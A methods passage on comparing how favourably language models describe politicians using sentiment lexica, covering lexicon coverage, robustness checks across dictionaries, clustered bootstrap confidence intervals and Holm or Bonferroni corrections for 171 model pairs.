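A lexicon may cover one model's vocabulary better than another's. If one model calls ministers *brave* and another calls them *indefatigable*, a small lexicon may contain only the first word. Reports should therefore give each model's coverage next to its score. When coverage differs a lot, having speakers rate the most frequent missing words from each model may help more than switching to a bigger lexicon. *What’s the Tone?* found that, in Dutch economic news, a dictionary's performance depended more on how many relevant keywords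 it contained than on its total number of sentiment words, and a small tailor-made list did as well as large established ones.

Rerunning the analysis with other lexica shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of lexicon. But it also allows what Chan and colleagues call "dictionary shopping". In their study, 9 of 37 scores gave a statistically significant result, and a researcher could report only those. They advise against using a second lexicon even as a robustness check, because two lexica often measure different things. For example, one may list words that reveal a writer's emotions and another may list words from product reviews.

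Their objection is right about unrelated dictionaries but too strict for lexica that all aim to measure valence. A researcher can avoid the risk by registering the main lexicon and the others in advance, then reporting whether the difference between two models has the same sign in every lexicon. Because lexica use different scales, the differences are easier to compare after dividing each by the standard deviation of that lexicon's scores.

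Suppose the main lexicon puts model A above model B by 0.2 standard deviations, and three others give differences of +0.3, +0.1 and -0.2. Model A scores higher in three of the four. The next step is to find the words that cause the negative difference. If the cause is a few wrong entries, the researcher can report the ranking with that explanation. If the lexica disagree about words that model A uses often, the data don't show which model is more favourable.

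### Counting people, not words

A study may have ten answers from each model about each of 200 politicians. Because answers about the same politician aren't independent, the unit of comparison is the politician.

Suppose model A's average score is 0.05 higher than model B's. For each of the 200 politicians, the researcher averages the scores of each model's ten answers and subtracts one average from the other. If the 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.09. Treating the 2,000 pairs of answers as independent, with the same standard deviation, would wrongly narrow the interval to between 0.04 and 0.06, and treating the words as independent would narrow it further.

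Bootstrapping gives such an interval without assuming a particular distribution. A program draws 200 politicians at random from the 200, allowing repeats, keeps all the answers about each one, and recalculates the difference between the models. After doing this 1,000 times, it takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Merzlyakova and colleagues did the same with questions instead of politicians. In *AccessEval*, the program would draw from the 234 original questions, because each ordinary answer appears in nine of the 2,106 pairs.

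Nineteen models form 171 pairs, so even if all the models were equally favourable, about eight or nine pairs would look significantly different at the 5% threshold. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/171, or about 0.0003. Holm's method is less strict but protects equally well against false positives. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/171, the next with 0.05/170 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

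Thresholds this small need more resampling, because 1,000 bootstrap samples can't reliably estimate a probability of 0.0003. At least 10,000 are necessary, and 100,000 would be better. The researcher can also plan fewer tests, for example by comparing each of the other 18 models only with one reference model, which raises the Bonferroni threshold to about 0.003. The total number of tests includes those on separate groups, such as men and women or left and right, and any that the researcher ran but left out of the paper.
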